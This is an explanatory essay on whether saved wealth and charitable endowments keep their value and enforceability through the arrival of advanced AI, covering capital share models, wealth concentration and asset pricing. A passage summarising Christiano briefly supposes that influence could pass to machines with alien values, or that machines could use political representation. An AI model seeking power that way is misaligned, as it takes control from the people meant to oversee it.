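# Whether saved wealth keeps its value and its owners' claims through the arrival of advanced AI

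## What would it mean for savings to survive the arrival of advanced AI?

Patient philanthropy is the practice of investing money now in order to give more, or give more effectively, later. A foundation that spends only part of its returns each year practises a mild form of it, and a donor who tells trustees to wait thirty years practises a strong one. Both depend on the savings still existing and being useful when the time comes to give. War, inflation and revolution have always threatened this. Advanced AI adds a different kind of uncertainty, because it could raise investment returns far above historical levels while also disrupting the laws, prices and governments that make investments worth having.

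Donors who wait usually do so to earn compound returns and to learn more about how to give. At 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes $4.3 million after thirty years. But the cost of doing good also rises, since the cheapest opportunities tend to go first. For example, saving a life in a poor country costs more as the country grows richer. If the cost rises by 3% a year, the $4.3 million does about 1.8 times as much good as the original million would have done at the start. Research may also find better uses for the money, and a donor who has already spent it cannot switch.

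But each year there is some chance of losing the money, and some chance of "value drift", in which the donor or the people who inherit control of the fund come to want something else. If these risks total 2% a year, over thirty years they cut the factor of 1.8 to 0.97, slightly worse than giving at once. So the ordinary case for patience depends on differences of a percentage point or two between rates that nobody knows very precisely.

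Advanced AI could change all of these rates at once, and by much more than that. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to multiply, plausibly by 10 to 100 times. Because of the risk of value drift, they also discuss handing control of the money irrevocably to independent foundations with binding constitutions. The conversation is informal and covers early research, so the range is closer to a considered guess than an estimate. Still, the prospect of such large returns has opened a dispute over whether altruists should give before, during or after the change.

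### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing nearly all human work. The transition is the period in which the economy moves from depending on human labour to running mainly on AI and machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do practically all the thinking work that people do. Definitions of AGI vary, and the wording can have financial consequences. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", but according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI and Microsoft may have agreed to define it in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that outperforms at least 90% of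 skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI could meet that definition some time before it transformed the economy, because transformation also requires robots, factories and power stations.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that happens once AI does the research that improves AI. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the thinking work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Each year, developers put about 4.5 times as much computation into the largest training runs, need about a third as much for the same result, and gain perhaps another factor of three from improvements made after training. This growth barely affects the total while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, total research effort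 grows much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years.

For a saver, the uneven pace of change in such a period may matter more than its overall speed. Laboratories and markets would speed up while courts, parliaments and boards of trustees mostly kept their old timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to settle questions of ownership under those conditions, including some that hardly any law covers yet, such as property claims on resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing rules for those claims now.

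The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects advanced AI sooner than it recently did. The group shortened its forecasts only slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 it judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down.

Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, data centres, buildings and software, together with the money and shares that give ownership of it. A claim is a legal right to wealth, such as a share, bond, bank deposit or land title. A data centre keeps computing whoever owns it, but a share in the company that runs it has value only as long as other people (registrars, judges, tax officials, the company's own managers) honour it. Savers therefore need their claims to survive, because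 they could lose everything even if the machines came through the transition undamaged.

### How savings can fail

Others may refuse to honour the claim. Expropriation is the taking of property from its owners by a state, a ruling group or AI systems, whether through outright seizure, a tax or a quiet change in the law. A limit that the investor accepted at the outset is not expropriation. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, gave everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, and committed to putting its mission ahead of those returns. An investor who received only the capped sum would have had the claim honoured in full.

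A claim can also lose value while everyone honours it. A new competitor may ruin a company whose shares the saver owns, or inflation may erode a bond's value. Savings can also grow but more slowly than everyone else's, leaving the saver with a smaller share of total wealth. Many economists expect owners of capital as a group to gain as human labour loses its value, but particular owners could still fall behind.

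Finally, savers may keep their full claim but find that it buys little that matters. AI may already have made the things altruists used to pay for abundant, or the things still scarce may not be for sale. Elon Musk has predicted that money will stop mattering altogether. Heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI told investors on its website that they could lose all their money and should regard an investment as a donation, because nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

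OpenAI's warning is weak evidence that money will lose its role, because companies have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of. It is still odd, since most risk notices concern failure and this one also covers a case in which the company reaches its goal and investors' returns mean little anyway. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi quotes a commentary that pairs the warning with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach). The two statements are compatible, because one company could come to own nearly everything while it remained unclear what a small shareholder could do with their shares.

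A single formula holds these possibilities together:

V = p × s × b

The good that a saver can expect to do with the savings after the transition is V = p × s × b, where p is the chance that others honour the claim, s is the share of world wealth that the claim then represents, and b is the good done per unit of that share. A levy that takes half of every holding counts as p = 0.5, because the expected result is the same as an even chance of losing everything.

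The formula uses a share of the world's wealth, where most investors would use a sum of money, because savings can grow while their share shrinks. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in a world whose total wealth is $500 trillion (a round figure, for illustration), so it owns two millionths of everything. Over the transition, its investments grow tenfold, to $10 billion, while the world's wealth grows twentyfold, to $10,000 trillion. The foundation's share has halved to one millionth.

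Whether the foundation has gained depends on what it wants to buy. If it wants to sway an election or outbid others for land, its rivals' budgets have on average grown twice as much as its own. A unit of share buys the same influence as before, so b is unchanged, and V has halved because s has. If it wants to buy mosquito nets, and nets cost what they always did, then $10 billion buys ten times as many. Each unit of share now represents much more wealth, so b has risen twentyfold, and V has risen tenfold even though s has halved. The foundation's bank balance has grown tenfold in both cases, so the balance alone is not a measure of its influence.

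Multiplying the averages of p, s and b can give a badly misleading answer, because the three are likely to move together. Suppose others honour the claim and two outcomes are equally likely. In one, AI companies take over most of the economy and the saver's share rises to four millionths, but nothing useful is left for an altruist to buy, so b is 0. In the other, the share is one millionth and b is 10. The average share is 2.5 millionths and the average b is 5, which multiply to 12.5 millionths. The correct expected value is 5 millionths, the average of 0 and 10. The safe procedure is to calculate V separately for each way the transition might go, then average the results.

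### The money at stake

AI companies have created much of the charitable wealth in question. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, put the new philanthropic assets from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at about $370 billion, an estimate she calls napkin math. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original OpenAI, owns 26% of a company then valued at $850 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and she takes them to own 13% of a company then valued at $900 billion. She adds a deliberately cautious figure for Anthropic's employees, whose gifts of shares the company matches with more shares.

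Two later sets of figures allow a check. The first is a tax filing that gives the OpenAI foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes it at length. The second comes from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) examines what the sale meant for Anthropic's charitable promises. Those promises include a new Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has contributed 5% of its shares and which did not exist when Ransohoff made her count.

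| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about $220 billion | $167 billion at the end of 2025 (Slashdot) |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | about $90 billion | $112 billion at the $83 offer price (Canelakes) |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | about $60 billion | about $66 billion at $83 (scaled from Canelakes) |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet in existence | about $70 billion at $83 (scaled from Canelakes) |
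| Total | about $370 billion | about $415 billion |

The right-hand total combines figures from different dates, and it is probably too low because OpenAI's valuation has risen since the end of 2025. It is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's wealth, using the same round figure of $500 trillion. That makes s small, but the total is very large by the standards of charity, since Americans gave $617 billion to all causes in 2025.

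This total is also unsteady. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* arrives at a similar one, perhaps $400 billion, and stresses how much it depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. In Anthropic's first days on the stock market, the combined value of the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund fell from about $156 billion on the Thursday when trading began to about $144 billion at the following Monday's close.

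The pools also differ in how enforceable the claims on them are. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares, and rights to more shares, that a court could enforce. The co-founders' promises are weaker. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with amounts, timing and recipients all undecided, so no charity has a claim in the sense defined above. The founders also may not sell for up to a year after the offering. They do not, however, need to hang on to most of their shares to keep a say in the company, which is a common motive for not selling or giving shares away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of a stake and still have a say in how the founders' controlling votes are cast.

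Few of these donors have announced a plan to wait, but many may end up waiting. Ransohoff assumes that they would like to spend about 10% a year, or $37 billion, and doubts that enough organisations exist to take it. She estimates that $50 billion a year would cover the entire budgets of a hundred organisations the size of GiveWell, which directs donations to highly cost-effective charities. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, a tiny share of its year-end assets, though it had started the year with only about $14 million. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Donors who cannot find enough to fund become patient philanthropists by default,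 and if the forecasters are right about the dates, most of their money will still be in shares when the transition begins.

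## Does capital gain when human labour loses its value?

Those shares are claims on capital, so their future depends partly on what capital earns. The capital share is the part of an economy's income that goes to owners of capital as profits, rent and interest, rather than to workers as pay. In rich countries it has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. In most economic models of automation, it rises towards 100% once machines can do nearly all work, which would be very good for owners as a group. But in the past, accumulating capital has tended to limit the returns on it, and this result depends on that changing.

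### Why capital has limited its own rewards

In a workshop with two workers and two hammers, a third hammer adds little because nobody has a free hand to swing it. As the number of hammers grows, employers compete for the people who can use them. Extra capital therefore raises wages and lowers the return on every unit of capital. Whether owners collectively gain depends on how fast the return falls. If the stock of capital doubles, their total income rises by a third when each unit earns a third less, but falls by a third when each unit earns two thirds less.

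In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare owners of capital to people who control the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more and slightly lowers the price the others get for their water. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to the people who drink the water.

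Economists describe the speed of this fall with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes and adding capital raises the capital share; when it is below 1, they are gross complements and adding capital lowers it.

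A constant-elasticity production function turns this into arithmetic. It gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a sets the capital share at the start. If firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r

In this example, capital's share of income starts at one third, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. Capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays fixed.

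With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. Ten to the power −1 is 0.1, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the capital share is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the ratio rises to 1.58, and the capital share is 1.58/2.58, or about 61%.

| After capital per worker rises tenfold | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
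|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (from 33%) | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Output | × 1.4 | × 2.2 | × 3.0 |
| Total income of capital owners | × 0.2 | × 2.2 | × 5.4 |
| Return on each unit of capital | × 0.02 | × 0.22 | × 0.54 |
| Wages | × 2.0 | × 2.2 | × 1.7 |

The middle column is the Cobb-Douglas function, which the original Solow growth model used. It fixes the shares of income that go to capital and labour, whatever happens to the quantities of each (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025).

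Wages rise in every column, including the one where labour's share falls from 67% to 39%. Labour's share of income can also fall while wages rise in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). In that model, an expansion of AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3.

### The evidence from the past

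The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital and labour have been substitutes for centuries, so that accumulation by the rich leads to further accumulation. Trammell and Patel take the more common view that the two have been complements. They cite firm-level and industry-level studies in which the return on capital falls quickly as capital grows. They also cite the finding that, among the most advanced economies, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker.

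Trammell and Patel also rely on *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a review that pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They read it as very robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But the review notes that economists have not agreed on a value for the elasticity, and it attributes most of the variation to how each study modelled technological change. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, supports Trammell and Patel's reading with a larger collection of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9, or 0.3 after correction for publication bias and two problems of method.

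At an elasticity of 0.3, the tenfold increase in the example would cut the capital share to about 0.2%. The actual share has not fallen anything like that far, although capital per worker has grown many times over since the Industrial Revolution. The example held technology fixed, but most inventions have saved labour by letting one worker use more machines. In effect, the supply of labour grew alongside the supply of capital, so spending on the two stayed roughly in proportion.

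The history of growth also suggests that labour has remained a bottleneck. If it hadn't, capital could have kept growth going by itself, and each better machine would have permanently raised the growth rate. Growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady for centuries.

Piketty's main evidence for substitution is that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, and the capital share dipped at the same time. If capital and labour were complements, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations, including heavy regulation of capital in that period and the distortion from counting housing as capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that housing and monopoly markups may account for much of the more recent measured rise in the capital share, and that a single elasticity of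 substitution for a whole economy may not be a stable quantity. These are fair reasons to distrust any exact figure, but weaker reasons to think that machines have been able to do without people.

### What full automation would change

All of these estimates come from economies in which people had to build, run and repair the machines. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages. But adding robots would no longer depend on having workers available, and robots could build more robots. The return on capital would then hold up as capital grew, and capital's share of income would approach 1.

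By the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in capital per worker takes the capital share to 83%, and a thousandfold rise takes it to 94%. Growth on that scale would take centuries in today's economy, but perhaps not in one where machines build copies of themselves.

Capital's share of income could also rise because machines take over tasks from people, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. When the economy needs every task and people still do some of them, the human tasks become relatively expensive, which supports labour's share and is known as the Baumol effect. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation spreads fast enough to outweigh this effect, and the capital share converges to one even when tasks are complements.

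A rising capital share increases a saver's share of world income but does not by itself increase their share of world wealth. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital today receives only about 0.3% of world income from it. They would receive about 1% if all income went to capital, but would still own 1% of the capital. How hard it is to keep that 1% would change, however. At present, workers save part of their wages and own the new capital their savings create, so existing owners' shares shrink unless they save heavily. Once wages are a tiny part of income, this dilution nearly disappears, and shares change only because some owners save more, or earn more, than others.

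### Who would end up with the most

Trammell and Patel expect those differences among owners to compound. In their account, the people who would eventually hold nearly everything are those who start out richest, are the most patient, invest in a way close to the Kelly rule, and are the most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way. Starting rich also gives investors access to investments that small investors cannot reach, such as shares in private companies.

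The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to risk for the highest expected logarithm of wealth, and so the fastest long-run growth. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and loses it with probability 40%, that share is 20% each round, and wealth typically grows about 2% a round. Staking 10% yields about 1.5%, and after a thousand rounds the Kelly bettor will typically have about 160 times as much as someone staking 10%. Staking 40% typically shrinks wealth slightly, because the losses are too large. Staking everything gives the highest average result, since a rare lucky gambler becomes extremely rich, but the chance of surviving twenty rounds is about 1 in 27,000.

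Trammell and Patel claim that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, then the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world, or any other share short of all of it, tends to 1 as time goes on. This result holds in the limit. Over a donor's horizon of ten or thirty years, there are few rounds of investment, so starting wealth and luck will matter more. Trammell and Patel also say that the rule is not optimal in any wider sense. They advise people who start out poorer to take unusually large risks, since they will probably go bust but have no other hope of catching up.

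When wages lose their value, an heir who squanders a fortune can't rebuild it by working, so Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts to limit what their descendants can spend. For the same reason, they expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel think this would hardly matter when investments return many times that.

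A foundation that earned 30% a year and paid out 5% would still grow about eightfold in ten years. But other owners would earn the high return too, so the payout would reduce the foundation's relative size as much as it does when returns are low. At any rate of return, the foundation would be about 40% smaller after ten years than a fund that started equal and spent nothing, and more than 90% smaller after fifty. It would still gain on owners who spend more than 5%, and over a short transition the loss would be modest. High returns would therefore make the payout rule unimportant only to a foundation that cared about its budget and not about its share of wealth.

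### The argument that shares would freeze

The idea that AI could lock in the distribution of wealth predates this debate. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano started from a simple model in which whoever controls resources today will control whatever those resources produce. Someone who owns 1% of all resources and reinvests everything keeps a 1% share. Those who spend fall behind, until patient owners hold nearly everything and the shares stop changing.

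The model does not match history, and Christiano gives four reasons. The next generation does not reliably share the values of the last. Most income goes to wages rather than to owners of capital. Governments tax or confiscate large holdings. Owners die and leave their money to managers whose aims differ slightly from theirs. These problems arise mostly because people are the world's most important resource and nobody can own the next generation.

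Christiano argued that machine intelligence would remove these obstacles. Owners could probably, eventually, choose their machines' values. A person with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine workers and receive 1% of what they earned. A machine manager that shared its founder's aims could run a fund indefinitely, which would also prevent the value drift that worries patient donors today. His answer on taxation is the weakest, since it supposes that machines might gain political representation and use it to protect the values they were given. Christiano called the likely result a "crystallization of influence", which he thought plausible but far from certain. He added that much influence might pass to machines with alien values before the shares of influence became fixed.

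L Rudolf L's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* applies similar reasoning to careers. Talent is difficult to buy today because it is rare, hard for outsiders to judge and often not for sale. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still far outperformed it. Once an AI matches the best engineer, anyone who can pay for the computers could run a thousand copies of it. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose their main way of catching up. Those who held significant capital at the start would keep their lead permanently.

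In reply, Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists eight reasons to doubt this picture. Several concern politics and property and have little to do with labour. For instance, Alexander thinks it quite likely that governments would tax fortunes down. Another reason is that fortunes are split among heirs, and rich people with artificial wombs and robot nannies might have thousands of children. Alexander does not expect this to matter much, since some rich people would have few children and so keep their fortunes whole.

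Alexander also considers a case in which everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Anyone who saves half their income has $25 million at the start of the second year. Savers would become vastly richer than their neighbours but would not catch up with people who were already rich, because $1 billion becomes $1 trillion over the same year and the ratio stays at 40,000 to 1. People born later would lose most, because they would start saving after the fastest growth was over. The widest gap might therefore be between generations, and on these assumptions a small holding acquired before the growth would be worth far more than a large one acquired after it.

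### How far would the capital share rise?

These arguments assume that labour's share of income nearly vanishes. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi accepts as "basic math" that extreme concentration follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he rejects several of those assumptions, including that humans would still be the main owners. Economists have mostly questioned the assumption about labour's share.

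The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make capital and labour much easier to swap, and that capital's share of income would then rise. But he argues that the share would reach 100% only in extreme conditions, if capital replaced labour so perfectly that people had no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital accumulated without limit.

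Capital can accumulate without limit only if the return on a new machine stays above a minimum forever. That minimum is the reward savers want for waiting, say 3% a year, plus the machine's yearly loss of value. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year because it wears out and fast progress makes it obsolete, which would put the minimum at 33%. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income settles at perhaps 70% or 80%.

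This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero, but it relies partly on obsolescence, whose effect is partly offset. A machine loses value because next year's model does the same work for less money, which also means next year's savings buy more machine capacity. Whether the return clears the hurdle then depends largely on how fast machines can build copies of themselves and on what they run short of. Albrecht mentions land as one possible constraint. Trammell and Patel in effect reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and that this share may stay low for a long time. If land did become the bottleneck, the income would go to its owners, who are savers too, and the shortage alone would not return it to workers.

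For an altruist with savings, the difference between a capital share of 80% and one of 100% is also fairly small, since either is more than double today's share. It matters much more to people who live on wages, and for whether those wages could still produce new fortunes that compete with the old ones.

What people want to buy may limit capital's gains. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Imas predicts that automated industries will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though the country produces far more food. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts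 to people wanting different things as they grow richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

Trammell takes this challenge seriously enough to construct a version of it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell supposes that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L according to

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people could live very well without human services. But if each person has one unit of human services and prices reflect the satisfaction that the last unit of each good adds, labour's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. This happens because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, like the water in the swamp.

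Computing offers a precedent, since the number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold while the share of income spent on computing has fallen. In a June 2026 debate that Patel hosted with Imas and Trammell, Trammell described Moore's law as a steady halving of what computation is worth, because people run out of uses for it about that fast. Patel pointed out that the trend may have reversed. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though far better chips were available.

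Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because new machine-made goods keep appearing and people do not just accumulate more of the same ones. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend everything on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because rivals kept bringing out new drinks. AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

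A second difficulty for human services is that they take up the customer's time. A listener could spend the evening of a concert on something else, and as the alternatives improve, fewer people will choose the concert even if it is free. A listener may prefer a human performer to an identical robot and still prefer some other entertainment to both.

Imas claims that labour's total share will stay substantial, though it need not hold steady. Rich households already spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. In an experiment with art prints, exclusivity added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that the rich have preferred human services since the Dark Ages, but new products have always offset that preference. Both economists cite the same study of American spending, in which richer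 households buy more labour-intensive goods, but labour's overall share still falls because technology lowers it by more than their spending raises it. Trammell has the stronger argument about labour's long-run share, which is what matters for savers.

How large the human sector could be is still uncertain, partly because Trammell and Imas start from different jobs. Trammell's examples are mostly performers and athletes, and all of American arts, entertainment and recreation makes up about 1.1% of national income. Imas thinks a doctor is a better example, because machines might do nearly all of a doctor's tasks while patients pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis. If such jobs count, the human sector would include education, care, hospitality and similar work, which already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Settling the matter would require data on how much people would pay to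 keep a human in each of these jobs when a machine could do the work equally well, and Imas says nobody has collected it.

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, relies more on history. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and the displaced workers moved into jobs that nobody had foreseen. Thompson expects something similar again, because "humans want humans". But the people who left the farms could move to work that still required people. In the June debate Trammell argued that no product has yet been fully automated. Across the whole supply chain for computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value, because people still do so much of the work. The farming figures offer no precedent for a world in which machines could do all of that work. In such a world, new jobs would have to be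 work that customers wanted a person to do for its own sake, which brings Thompson back to Imas's argument.

Even if most people grew tired of machine-made goods, a few might not. Someone who always wants more capital, whether to explore space or to compete over who owns most, has a reason to save more than anyone else. Over time such people would own most of the wealth, and the economy would come to reflect their spending. Imas replied that the great industrialists built libraries, and that if most people had all the machines they wanted, the return on saving would fall and even the rich would spend more. He had no answer, however, to the suggestion that a handful of exceptions could be enough.

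One of Trammell's examples of a person who would never have enough capital is a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible and could use every additional machine. People who always wanted more capital have existed before without taking over the economy, because their heirs wasted the money or they put it into foundations that spent it. Trammell's argument therefore depends on owners living much longer or on trusts that really bind, and nobody has yet shown that either is possible on the necessary scale.

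## Which kinds of wealth would share in the gains?

Capital as a whole could gain while a particular saver owned assets that did not. Suppose that governments, courts and companies honour every claim, so that p = 1 in the formula V = p × s × b. The saver's share of world wealth, s, then depends on what the saver owns. In the earlier example the world's wealth grew twentyfold over the transition, so a holding had to grow twentyfold to keep the same share. Banknotes, houses and thirty-year bonds have no obvious way to grow that much. Some company shares might, but probably only a minority.

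### Why fast growth can make prices fall

Growth does not automatically raise the price of an asset. A bond or a share promises money later, and its price depends on how much people will give up now to get it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years value an extra dollar today more than an extra dollar then. They would rather spend than lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate, and the price of any given future payment falls. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends on shares to rise under full automation but say share prices may fall, and they credit the explanation to Chow and colleagues (2025).

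A bond that pays 1 in thirty years and nothing before then is worth 1/1.04³⁰, or about 0.31, at 4% interest. If the rate jumps to 20%, the bond is worth 1/1.2³⁰, or about 0.004, a loss of nearly 99%, even though the borrower still pays the 1 on the due date. A saver who had instead kept the 0.31 in short-term loans, and could lend it out again each year at the new rate, would have about 73 by that date.

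A share differs from a bond because its payments can grow. If a company will pay a dividend of 1 next year and raise it by g every year after that, an investor who wants a return of r should pay

1/(1 + r) + (1 + g)/(1 + r)² + (1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/(r − g)

Faster growth therefore raises the share's price only if g rises by more than r. A common rule in economics is r = 1% + 2g, with both rates measured after inflation. The 1% reflects impatience, and the 2 reflects how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With growth of 2%, r is 5% and the share costs about 33 times its dividend. With growth of 10%, r is 21% and the share costs about 9 times its dividend. The price would fall by almost three quarters as soon as investors expected the faster growth.

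The ratio doesn't show how much faster the dividend then grows. If dividends grew 10% a year, the share price would take about 17 years to overtake the path it would have followed under 2% growth. An owner who reinvested the dividends would be ahead after about nine years. Dividends could also jump at the start, as capital took over income that now goes to workers. If the capital share rose at once from a third to nearly all of income, and existing firms received the whole increase, dividends would triple. The price would then be 27 times the old dividend, still below 33.

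Most of the fall comes from the 2 in the rule, and economists disagree on that number. If it were 1, r and g would rise by the same amount, and growth would have no effect on the ratio.

| Growth | Price ÷ dividend if r = 1% + 2g | if r = 1% + 1.5g | if r = 1% + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 17 | 29 | 100 |
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 100 |

A fall in prices also affects s less than it seems to. If every long-lived asset loses three quarters of its price at once, everyone who holds such assets keeps the same share of the total. Owners lose if their payments lie further off than average or cannot grow, as with long bonds. A donor who had planned to sell shares that month to pay for something would also lose, because wages and other costs would not have fallen with the market.

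### Cash and gold

Banknotes earn no interest, so if the economy grew 10% a year for ten years, they would lose about 60% of their value relative to the economy, even without inflation. Deposits and short-term loans to governments would do better, because lenders can renegotiate the rate every few months. Under the rule above, they would pay 21% when growth was 10%. A saver who reinvested all the interest would see their wealth grow faster than the economy, because other owners spend part of their returns.

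That is too favourable to cash, because the rule has only one interest rate. In practice, safe loans usually pay much less than shares earn over long periods, and banks often pass on only part of a rise in interest rates. Cash holders also gain nothing from any jump in profits at the start of the transition. Still, cash that earns interest would probably hold its value far better than long bonds through a sudden change in growth, even though many investors consider both safe.

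Gold, unlike cash, pays no interest, but its price can move. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, warned his investors about gold in a letter of 24 November 2026. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his argument that savers whose long bonds have collapsed will move into gold, but that if AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, gold will become plentiful and its price will collapse too.

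Mining asteroids within about five years would be extraordinarily fast, but the case against gold does not depend on it. People hold an asset that pays no interest only if they expect its price to rise about as fast as money they could lend at interest. Gold is therefore worth 68% of the price they expect in ten years if the interest rate is 4%, and 16% if the rate is 20%. If the rate rose from 4% to 20%, buyers would have to expect a future price about four times as high to leave today's price unchanged. That could happen, since the supply is nearly fixed for now and a richer world might want more gold. But gold would then keep its share of world wealth only as long as demand for it grew along with that wealth.

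### Houses and land

Trammell and Patel describe the ordinary house as a form of capital almost uniquely unsuited to automation. It doesn't help anyone make computers, robots, training data or energy, and very rich people will not compete to buy it. They say quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would take no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Most of a typical home's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people. This affects who gains, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

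Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion from the supply side. According to Landymore, Aschenbrenner expects robots to construct buildings very cheaply and almost anywhere, which would destroy the premium people pay for a good location. This seems right for the part of the premium that people pay for a shorter commute, but less so for the rest. If Imas is correct that people will keep paying for human company and human services, they may also keep paying to live near other people, even when nobody commutes.

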